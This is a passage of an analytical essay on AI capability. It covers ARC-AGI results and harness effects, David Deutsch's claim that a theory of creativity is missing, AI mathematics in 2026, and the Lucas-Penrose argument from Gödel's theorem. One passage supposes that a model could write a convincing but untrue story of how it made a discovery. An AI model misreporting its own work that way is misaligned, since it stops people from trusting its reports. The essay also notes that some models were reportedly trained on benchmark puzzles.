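On ARC-AGI-1, at least, bigger models alone had achieved very little by 2024, and the large gains came when people found better ways to use computing. The moderate form of the superintelligence prediction would lead us to expect this, but we can't infer from it how hard the next method will be to find.

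### Drawing the right grid without knowing the rule

A system might draw the correct grid without learning the rule in a form it can use for other tasks. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this with five further tasks for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle. In the grey-square puzzle, a model would have to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from coloured rows to the grey squares. A person who understood the puzzle could presumably do all five.

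GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 drew the correct grid for 84 to 89% of the puzzles, and two Chinese models did so for 63 and 73%. The models passed all five further tasks on 21 to 58% of the puzzles, but on 1 to 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand. They also often contradicted a rule that they had written down correctly.

These numbers look worse than they are. A model that passed each of the five tasks 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues mostly ran the models at low reasoning effort, and all five models are now several months old. Most importantly, they did not measure how ordinary people do on these tasks. The low result on the new puzzles still suggests that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 overstate what those models had learned, particularly since developers had reportedly trained some of them on its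 public puzzles.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on definitions of human-level AI, raises a related worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 only partly addresses this. Exploring a game takes more than completing a grid does, but the games are still small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal.

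### One model, two harnesses

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores came from the same model and the same hidden games, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model each problem, determines which tools it can use, and controls what information it keeps from one request to the next.

With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces older parts with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

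Suppose a door in one of the games opens only after the player has stepped on two pads. On move five, the model works out that the pads matter and plans a route to the second one. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning available on move six. The Standard harness discards it, so if the model noted only "pad at top left changes colour", it has to work out again why the pad matters.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
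|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and also used less computing. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that these runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. A shortage of computing therefore can't explain the lower score. The computer also had room to store the old reasoning, but the software discarded it.

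In the table, raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. So much of the extra reasoning in the Standard runs probably repeated work the model had already done.

But the harness accounts for only part of Astra's score. OpenAI had tried the same two memory features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, using the public games, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. Astra did far better. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the headline comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the effect of the harness with that of the newer model. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra is much better even without the memory features. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the harness how much of that improvement came from more training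 compute.

Other companies report similar jumps from the harness alone. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI models, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, up from 30.16%, and TNW reports that an Nvidia harness also got Opus 5 through every level. These claims need more caution, because a developer who looks at the games while building a harness can put his own understanding into it, which would be what Chollet calls buying skill. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which uses general features that OpenAI offers to any programmer.

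ARC Prize argues that its Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and that a future human-level AI should be able to cope with it. That is a reasonable case for using it to compare models. But under this harness models lose their reasoning after every move, which the human players didn't, so a low score is poor evidence that a model cannot learn.

### What researchers still call missing

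Several prominent researchers say that today's systems lack something that more computing power won't provide. One is Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" was the best argument for computing power. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions while in use. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also listed continual learning among the missing abilities, with long-term planning and consistency.

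Continual learning means that a system keeps changing from what it does. A new employee who learns in March that one customer always pays late will still know it in June. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The memory features that helped Astra were a substitute within a single game, because they let the model build on what it had found out. Developers can extend this by saving notes between jobs, but nobody knows whether notes can replace learning that changes the model itself. One could find out by giving a system that learns this way a job for six months, then comparing it with a fresh copy that has only its notes. If the two did equally well on new cases, notes would be enough for that job.

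Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, emphasises learning from few examples. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against part of this. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text before its first game, and Chollet's formula also divides by that experience. Astra therefore learns some new things quickly, though it may still have needed far more experience than a person to gain that ability.

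Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, argues that predicting text will not give a machine a model of the physical world. He means an internal picture of how things move, fit together and respond, which the machine can use to predict what an action will do. Astra built something like this for the ARC games by writing down their mechanics in its own algebraic shorthand, which it then used to plan. Unlike kitchens and roads, however, those games follow exact rules on a flat grid.

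### Understanding what a picture implies

A recent test comes closer to testing LeCun's objection. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 AI models 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars, or why a man who was running after a bus has stopped. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%.

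Astra's score fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so the questions do require looking at them. An AI model graded the answers, but two models from other companies agreed with more than 95% of its grades. The human score probably overstates human ability somewhat, because the team kept only questions on which all its reviewers agreed, about 15% of those it wrote.

Letting Astra reason for longer, which takes more computing power, generally raised its overall score, but not its score on every type of question. On questions about what had happened before the scene, its score fell from 64% at the third-highest effort setting to 50% at the second-highest. On questions about what is within reach, it scored 22% at both medium and maximum effort. Letting a model inspect the pictures with tools helped more. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3% on a subset of the questions,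 using about fifteen times as many reasoning tokens. Even with tools, the best result was 59.3%.

Only 5% of the failures were errors of logic. In 53% of them the model misread something visible, such as a size or the direction a person was facing, and in 41% it failed to infer something that wasn't shown. Tools reduced many of these errors, but had almost no effect on one kind, in which the model assumed that two objects overlapping in the picture were lined up in space. This fits LeCun's view that something about space is missing.

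Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models were in the test, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Import AI 476*. He thinks language models do well enough to count against the many people who had said that visual reasoning would require separate models of two- and three-dimensional space. The trend gives him some support, since Astra closed more than a third of the gap between Sol and the human score. But we can't tell from a score of 53.6% whether the same methods will close the remaining gap, or whether a model has developed an internal picture of space or manages without one.

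### Has the target moved?

Chollet rejects the long-standing complaint by defenders of AI that critics change their demands. He quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever a computer became able to do something, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet argues that a person who plays excellent chess must have learned to, so we can infer that she is good at learning, but we can't infer this about a program whose skill came from its engineers.

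That answer is fair for chess, but it applies less well to ARC, which Chollet designed so that doing well on it would require learning. The cases above and earlier in this report give a short list of things people expected machines to need.

| What people expected to be necessary | What happened |
|---|---|
| Planning, study and other general abilities, for championship chess (the psychologist Allen Newell, 1973) | Deep Blue won in 1997 by searching moves, without most of them |
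| A learning rule other than backpropagation, for large networks (Bostrom, 1998) | Engineers made backpropagation work at far larger scale |
| Efficient learning of new rules, for ARC (Chollet, 2019) | Reasoning models came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1, though many failed other uses of the same rules |
| Human efficiency in exploring new games (ARC Prize, before March 2026) | GPT-6 Astra surpassed it in September 2026 |
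| Intuition about what a scene implies (Guo and colleagues, 2026) | Still well below people |

Engineering produced the performance in the first four cases, but only the fourth is a clear case of engineers supplying the ability that people had named. Deep Blue didn't need the abilities on Newell's list, large networks didn't need a new learning rule, and it is unclear how well the reasoning models had learned ARC's rules. Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and they aren't a random sample, because people remember the predictions that failed. A proper count would need a list drawn up before the results were known.

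Vague claims are hard to count. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* recounts that Chollet said in a podcast, soon after co-founding ARC Prize, that large language models were a dead end on the way to human-level AI. Whether Astra's results count against him depends on whether a model with months of reinforcement learning and a memory system is still just a language model, which is unclear from his remark.

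ARC Prize handled its prediction about efficiency better. It expected even an AI that solved the games to need more actions than people, and when Astra needed fewer, ARC Prize said so. It had also announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove human-level AI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it declined to call Astra human-level. But if passing a test wouldn't show that a machine has general intelligence, only failing it could tell us much about whether the machine has it.

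A claim that an ingredient is missing is testable only if the sceptic says beforehand which tasks require it and what score would show that a system has it. The tasks must be new to the developers, and ordinary people must have tried them under similar conditions. The sceptic also has to state which harnesses, tools and costs are allowed. Finally, the sceptic must specify which changes would count as adding the ingredient, because otherwise sceptics could attribute any success to a new ingredient and their opponents could attribute any failure to a lack of computing power.

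Someone who agrees with LeCun could claim, for example, that no system will score 90% on new questions like those in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* before 2030, with any harness, unless its makers train it separately to predict how physical scenes change. If a language model without such training reached 90% in 2028, the claim would be false. If the first system to reach 90% had that training, and similar systems without the training stayed near 60%, that would be good evidence that the training was the missing ingredient.

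## Deutsch's claim that a theory of creativity is missing

Most researchers who say that today's systems lack something name an ability that engineers might add, such as continual learning. David Deutsch, who proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis in 1985, thinks the missing piece is a theory of how people create explanations. Nobody yet has one, he says, and until somebody does, neither faster computers nor better test scores will bring us closer to a machine that thinks. He argues this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, which is available in abridged form from the Oxford Martin School (2012).

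### The argument step by step

Deutsch begins with universality, which he takes to cover every physical object, including the brain. Some program can therefore do whatever a brain does. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program with every cognitive ability that people have, must be possible. Penrose rejects this step. Deutsch (2002), in *It from Qubit*, adds that there is every reason to think the brain is an ordinary computer, not a quantum one.

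He then argues that only people can create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, meaning that people make guesses and look for what is wrong with them. In *The Beginning of Infinity* Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary. A Greek myth explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter must spend part of each year in the underworld. A story about a different god's grief would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because any alternative would also have to explain why Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

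Deutsch denies that people get such explanations by extrapolating from data. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. He was not surprised when the first two digits changed to 20, because he knew how people number years.

Nobody knows how to program the ability to create new explanations. Deutsch compares expecting AGI without knowing how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly once we build them tall enough. He argues that testing a program's output can't make up for the missing knowledge. A programmer who wants to convert temperatures can list the right output for each input and check the program against the list. But if she wants a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, she can't list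 the acceptable explanations without creating them herself, and then the program's explanation wouldn't be new.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch applies this to chess. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A person can decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or to invent a different game, but more narrowing will never give a program that option. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, summarises a talk in which he therefore says that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

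Deutsch suggests in *Creative Blocks* that the missing theory might be quite short. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he argues that the information for how to do it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He thinks it plausible that "just a single idea" stands between us and AGI. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if thinking needs four components and chimpanzees have three, a small genetic change could supply the fourth, while someone starting with a computer has to supply all four.

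Even if every step so far is right, the conclusion about hardware also depends on the argument's most doubtful premise, that people can't build a thinking program before they understand thinking.

### Simulated people and superintelligence

Deutsch accepts that people could in principle exist inside computers. He says the person is the running program, not the computer, and that defining people by how much carbon they contain would be racist. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published by Conversations with Tyler (2021), he said there is nothing to him except the program running in his brain. He also thinks it unlikely that the capacity to suffer is separate from the capacity to explain. His view is a strong form of substrate independence, but it implies that even a planet-sized computer would contain no people without the right program.

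Copying a brain would still not require the missing theory. Deutsch accepts that this must be possible, and illustrates it with Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a company runs copies of its clients' brains in a virtual world. To save money, the company uses a second program that replaces any piece of the simulation with code that has the same effect in fewer steps. Eventually this program deletes all the clients and reports that the simulation "generates no output".

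The joke is a problem for Bostrom's low estimate of the computing power a simulation needs. If his simulators simplify the brains as well as the surroundings, they need to know which steps make up a person's thinking and which merely produce her behaviour. They could copy the brain exactly without knowing this, but to make a copy that needs less computing power, they would need some of the theory that Deutsch says is missing.

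Deutsch disagrees with Bostrom more directly about superintelligence. He denies that an AGI could be to us as we are to insects, because a human brain is universal and can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory. If better hardware speeds up AGIs, he says, the same technology will speed up people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel doubted that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. He also asked how the theory accounts for the fact that roughly one in five American adults can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch attributes such differences to people's ideas, which he regards as software.

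Even if Deutsch is right about that, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require thoughts that no human could have. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do about nineteen years of human thinking in a week. It would count as superintelligent as long as nobody could speed up living brains by the same factor.

### Why Deutsch rejects the simulation hypothesis

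Deutsch objects to the idea that we live in a simulation, for reasons that have little to do with creativity. In *It from Qubit* he considers the suggestion that all of reality is a program running on a "Great Simulator". He argues that a program runs the same way on any suitable hardware, so the people inside it could never discover the physics of the machine, and accepting the idea would mean giving up on explanation. The science writer John Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether he ever wondered if we live in a simulation, and Deutsch replied that he rejects all supernatural explanations, including that one.

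Cowen suggested that Deutsch was rejecting an empirical claim on methodological grounds. Deutsch answered that the claim isn't empirical. If somebody said we could reach the computer's graphics processor and cause strange effects in our world, we could test that. But as far as he can tell, the theory that we live in a simulation with no way out is no different from the theory that Zeus or Odin is in charge.

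The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker calls the Great Simulator a straw man. People like him, who think the universe is a computation, believe that it runs itself without an underlying machine. That is a fair reply for his own view, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's simulators, who do use a machine.

Deutsch's objection works well against simulators about whom we know nothing. It is weaker against Bostrom's simulators, who are descended from people like us and whose computers obey the physics we know. If a hypothesis puts part of reality beyond investigation, scientists have a good reason not to work on it, but it could still be true.

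Deutsch's moral views bear more directly on Bostrom's argument. He says that evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world would, if it succeeded, be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering along the way. A faithful simulation of human history would also contain all of history's suffering. If nearly all posthuman civilisations shared his view, hardly any would run such a simulation, which is Bostrom's second alternative.

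### Evolution had no theory

Natural selection involves no understanding, yet it produced human minds. Deutsch agrees that evolution creates knowledge, such as how to carry out photosynthesis, though not explanations. Engineers might therefore be able to evolve or train a thinking program without a theory of creativity.

In 2012 Deutsch answered that evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to programs and keep the best, would need a judge that can recognise thinking, and that such a judge would itself have to think. But natural selection produced thinking people without such a judge, by favouring whoever left more descendants. By 2019 he objected that the experiment would be cruel and might produce a society that suppresses all new ideas. Those are reasons not to try it, and the first assumes that it could work.

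Repeating evolution would take a lot of computing. Cotra's forecast puts the total computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ operations. That is far more than anyone can afford now, but Bostrom's planet-sized computer could do it in a tenth of a second. The estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which might take much more computing to simulate. Still, a civilisation with hardware like that could probably substitute computing power for a theory of creativity, at least in part.

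Deutsch's own account of human origins makes the premise look even weaker. He argues that our ancestors' brains evolved because it was useful to copy complicated skills, such as making fire. He rejects the idea that they evolved because innovation was useful, since almost nobody innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. People can't copy a skill directly from someone else's brain, so they have to guess what each action is for. In his view, the ability to create explanations therefore arose from pressure to imitate.

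Developers train language models to imitate what people write. If imitation led to creativity in humans, it might do so in language models too. A follower of Deutsch could reply that a child works out the purpose of an action from a few examples, while a model trained on trillions of words can imitate text by learning surface patterns.

Deutsch described on Conversations with Tyler how the primatologist Richard Byrne watched gorillas that had learned a complicated way of getting at a food. Some had injured thumbs that made one of the movements useless, but they still made it every time. Deutsch infers that they had copied the movements without knowing what they were for. One could test a model for this kind of copying by changing a task so that one familiar step no longer serves any purpose, and seeing whether the model drops it. The ARC models that Beger and colleagues tested sometimes failed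 in a similar way, by contradicting a rule they had just written down correctly.

Deutsch's picture of AI as ever narrower also fits chess programs better than language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, but it could also translate and do simple arithmetic from a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had designed it to do either. Deutsch could answer that developers still impose the goal from outside. But evolution selected humans only for reproduction, and some people still choose goals that conflict with it, such as becoming celibate monks.

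### Can a machine learn explanations from data?

The other disputed premise is that explanations never come from data. Deutsch mainly criticizes Bayesian updating, the rule for changing the probability of an idea when new evidence arrives. He objects that the rule can choose among guesses or adjust them but can't produce a new one.

His critics on LessWrong reply with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that starts with every program that might have produced the data. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that contradict the data are discarded, and the weighted predictions of the rest are combined. Given the years from 1900 to 1999, one surviving program counts upwards, while another does the same but jumps back to 1900 after 1999. If the extra instruction takes ten bits, the plain counter has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, and the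 favoured prediction is 2000. This kind of induction can therefore handle the change from 1999 to 2000. It also never has to create a new guess, because it starts with all of them.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which will ever finish. Participants in the discussion mention versions with a time limit. Another participant compares testing every possible program to proposing a Go player that considers every possible sequence of moves.

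The two sides disagree less than they seem to. One critic says that creativity is just search, guided by experience of similar problems. Another replies that this is about as helpful as saying that dark matter is just physics. Deutsch grants that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but he denies that its objective is fixed in advance, because people revise their objectives as they go. So the open questions are how a system finds promising guesses among many bad ones, and whether it can improve its own standard for judging them.

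Current systems can do a limited kind of conjecture and criticism. Greenblatt, for example, had GPT-4o write 8,000 programs for each ARC puzzle and discarded the failures. However, he judged the programs by a fixed standard, which was whether they reproduced the puzzle's examples.

Deutsch also has a mathematical argument. According to Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, he has worked on a theorem by Popper and David Miller about the limits of induction. Suppose two closed drawers may each contain a coin, and whoever filled them tended to treat them alike. There is a 40% chance that both contain coins, 40% that neither does, 10% that only the first does and 10% that only the second does. If you open the first and find a coin, the probability that both contain coins rises from 40% to 80%.

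Popper and Miller ask how much of that increase concerns anything you haven't seen. Call the evidence e (the first drawer has a coin) and the hypothesis h (both do). The hypothesis amounts to e together with a second claim, "if the first drawer has a coin, so does the second". Only the second claim goes beyond the evidence, they say, and its probability changes by:

−(1 − P(h given e)) × (1 − P(e)) = −(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.1

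It falls from 90% to 80%. The formula can never give a positive number, so evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

The arithmetic is right, but I don't think it supports Deutsch's conclusion. The probability that the unopened drawer contains a coin has risen from 50% to 80%, which is what most people mean by learning from experience. The "if" claim started at 90% partly because it counts as true whenever the first drawer is empty. Deutsch's simpler point is stronger, namely that somebody had to think of the idea that one person filled both drawers in the same way.

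Deutsch also criticizes the Bayesian picture as an account of values. In a passage quoted in the opening post of the LessWrong discussion, he says it implies that values grow stronger when they are rewarded and die out when they are punished. People sometimes keep their values despite punishment. Deutsch mentioned to Cowen the Oxford monument to men who let themselves be burned alive rather than give up a religious opinion. But Bayesian updating is a rule about beliefs, and someone can follow it without basing her values on rewards. The objection applies better to reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

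### The quantum gravity test

In September 2025 Deutsch said publicly what would change his mind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was speaking at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin and had named *The Beginning of Infinity* as his favourite book. His host, Mathias Döpfner, then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*.

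Altman asked Deutsch whether a future model, GPT-8, would convince him if it worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it had done so and why it had picked that problem. Deutsch agreed that it would. Quantum gravity is the theory physicists have long sought to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes part of Altman's question.

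Deutsch cares about the story behind a solution as much as the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that science starts with somebody seeing a problem. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2019, that we would recognise an AGI when we saw one, but that this ability wouldn't help anyone to build it.

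The story is the weak part of the test, because a model that has read hundreds of scientists' memoirs can write a convincing account of its own discovery whether or not the account is true. Quantum gravity is also such a famous problem, and now such a famous test, that choosing it would show very little. Dated records of the model's work would be better evidence. If the story is that a puzzle about black holes had bothered the model for months, investigators could check whether it had kept returning to that puzzle before anyone asked it to, and what it had put aside to do so.

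### Einstein without Einstein

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested training a system only on what people knew up to about 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Because the answer is already known, physicists could check the result quickly, whereas a proposed theory of quantum gravity might take them decades to confirm.

A system trained on everything up to the end of 1911 would get the problem and the first step towards general relativity from Einstein's own papers. He had the central idea in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel his own weight, and he published on it that year and again in 1911. The system would still have to find the curved geometry and the equations, which took Einstein years. A cutoff of early 1907 would be a better test of what Deutsch means by creativity, provided that nobody prompts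 the system to look for a new theory of gravity.

In late 2025 a group at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models with four billion parameters each. One of them was trained only on texts written before the First World War. The group built it for historians, who can ask it what people expected to happen next. It learned from about 80 billion tokens, around a seventeenth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. If a model of that size failed to discover relativity, we would learn almost nothing from its failure, because the same design trained on so little text would do badly even at physics already in the textbooks.

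Success would mean more if the researchers could rule out leaks. A misdated library scan, a later editor's footnote, or a helpful question from a physicist who knows where the argument should lead might reveal the answer.

### Machine mathematics in 2026

AI systems have come closest in mathematics to producing the kind of new knowledge Deutsch has in mind. To judge how close, we need to know who chose the problems, which results have been verified, and whether they explain anything.

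FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems collected by Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the original 50. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The corrections were substantial, since Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the improvement over fourteen months is still enormous. However, mathematicians chose these problems and already knew the answers, and the score depends only on the final answers, so it measures competent performance.

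The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test, because many of them are still unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he knew of no solution, and that the model had found solutions in papers he had missed. The search was useful, but the proofs weren't new.

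A stronger case came in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People had posed the problem, and a person ran the two systems. Nat Sothanaphan then translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics to make it easier to follow.

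On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to look for them. A Lean proof establishes only the statement entered into Lean, so people still have to check that this statement matches the original problem.

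If even a few dozen of these results hold up, they refute one of Deutsch's arguments in mathematics. He said that nobody could specify an acceptable new explanation without creating it first. But developers can specify that a proof must pass Lean's checks and reward a system for finding one, because Lean can verify a correct proof that no human has thought of. The argument holds better for dark matter, where countless bad theories would fit the data and no program can yet pick out the good ones.

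Deutsch could still say that a proof isn't an explanation, and he would often be right. For example, adding up the first few odd numbers always gives a square, as in 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. You can prove this with a few lines of algebra and still not understand why it is true. You can also prove it by picturing a square of tiles and noticing that an L-shaped border around two of its sides always takes the next odd number of tiles. The picture shows why the result is true, and it might make you wonder what happens with cubes.

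Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show which of these two kinds it is, but mathematicians can find out by trying to use its ideas elsewhere. If one of the 722 manuscripts introduced a new definition, and in a year or two other people were using it to solve problems the model never saw, that would be good evidence that the model had found an explanation. To meet Deutsch's full standard, the model would also need to have chosen the problem, and people posed the questions about fluids, the zeta function and the Hodge conjecture before there were any AI systems to answer them.

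## The claim that understanding cannot be computed: Lucas, Penrose and a 2025 paper

Deutsch thinks a program for human understanding exists and that nobody has found it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose think there is no such program. They base this on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In 2025, four physicists used the same theorem to argue that our universe can't be a simulation. If any of these arguments from Gödel's theorem is right, the missing ingredient is a process no computer can carry out.

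### A true sentence that a system can't prove

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are mechanical, so a computer can apply them. We can also treat any program that prints mathematical statements as a formal system.

Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. If we give each symbol a digit, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", the formula 0 = 0 becomes the number 121. A proof is a list of formulas, so it also becomes a number. Whether a number encodes a valid proof is then a question of arithmetic, much like whether it is divisible by seven.

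Gödel used a code of this kind to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G". If the system could prove G, some number would encode the proof, and by checking that number the system could also prove that G is false. Proving both G and its opposite would make the system inconsistent, so a consistent system can't prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

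The theorem applies to every consistent system that includes simple arithmetic. Adding G as an axiom doesn't avoid this, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable sentence.

The argument shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the system can't prove its own consistency, and most of the dispute about minds depends on this result.

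### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem shows minds are not machines. Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline it goes:

1. Suppose that some program, F, captures all the mathematical reasoning that people are capable of.
2. Our reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
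3. By Gödel's theorem, F has a sentence G(F) that is true but that F can't prove.
4. We can follow Gödel's argument and see that G(F) is true.
5. We can therefore establish something that F can't, which contradicts step 1.
6. The same reasoning works against any other program, so our mathematical understanding is not an algorithm.

Lucas describes this as a game. His opponent proposes a particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds a sentence it can't prove. The opponent may add that sentence to the machine, or a procedure that keeps generating such sentences, but the result is a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas later called his argument a schema for constructing disproofs, one for each machine, and not a simple proof that minds are better than machines.

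Turing had already objected in 1950 that beating one machine in this way is a petty triumph, since some cleverer machine could answer the same question. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. This limits what his argument can show about superintelligence, because a machine might, as he accepts, outdo a human mind in nearly all respects and still fail on its own Gödel sentence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only superiority in practically every field, so such a machine might qualify.

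### Do we know that our reasoning is consistent?

Most critics think the argument fails at step 4. We can see that G(F) is true only if we can see that F is consistent.

We can often show that a familiar system is consistent. Mathematicians prove the consistency of ordinary arithmetic by using set theory, a stronger system. But a computer that has the axioms of set theory can find the same proof, so people have no advantage. The argument requires F to contain everything that people could ever use, which leaves them no stronger system with which to check it.

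The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas answered that people are fallible but not inconsistent. He argued that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people reject most statements and withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction.

That is a reasonable description of how people behave, but it doesn't establish that our best methods are free of hidden contradictions. Around 1900 the logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on the principle that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then found that this principle leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Lucas mentions this failure of early set theory, and says that we would rebuild arithmetic if the same thing happened to it. But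 we can be willing to repair a system without knowing whether it needs repair. Lucas also says that we may assert our own consistency on informal grounds, but a machine could do that too, by treating its consistency as a well-supported guess.

David Chalmers, the philosopher who proposed "sim blockers", examines Penrose's version in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He allows that our reasoning may be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, but points out that F might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain. If somebody printed out such a program, we couldn't tell that it was consistent or discover by introspection that it was our own.

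Penrose had tried to rule this out by arguing that F must consist of axioms and rules, that people can see each axiom is true and each rule valid, and that mathematicians would never rely on rules they found fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replies that a program need not take this form. A neural network takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no, with no list of axioms to inspect. Logicians can construct a set of axioms and rules that gives the same answers, but the rules might be as complicated as the network.

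### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers thinks is better and says most commentators missed. In this one, the mathematician doesn't have to check F. She reasons: "Suppose I am F. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound. Then F together with the true statement 'I am F' is also sound. Call this larger system F′. Its Gödel sentence is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it. But I have just worked out that it's true, using only F and the supposition that I am F. So I can't be F."

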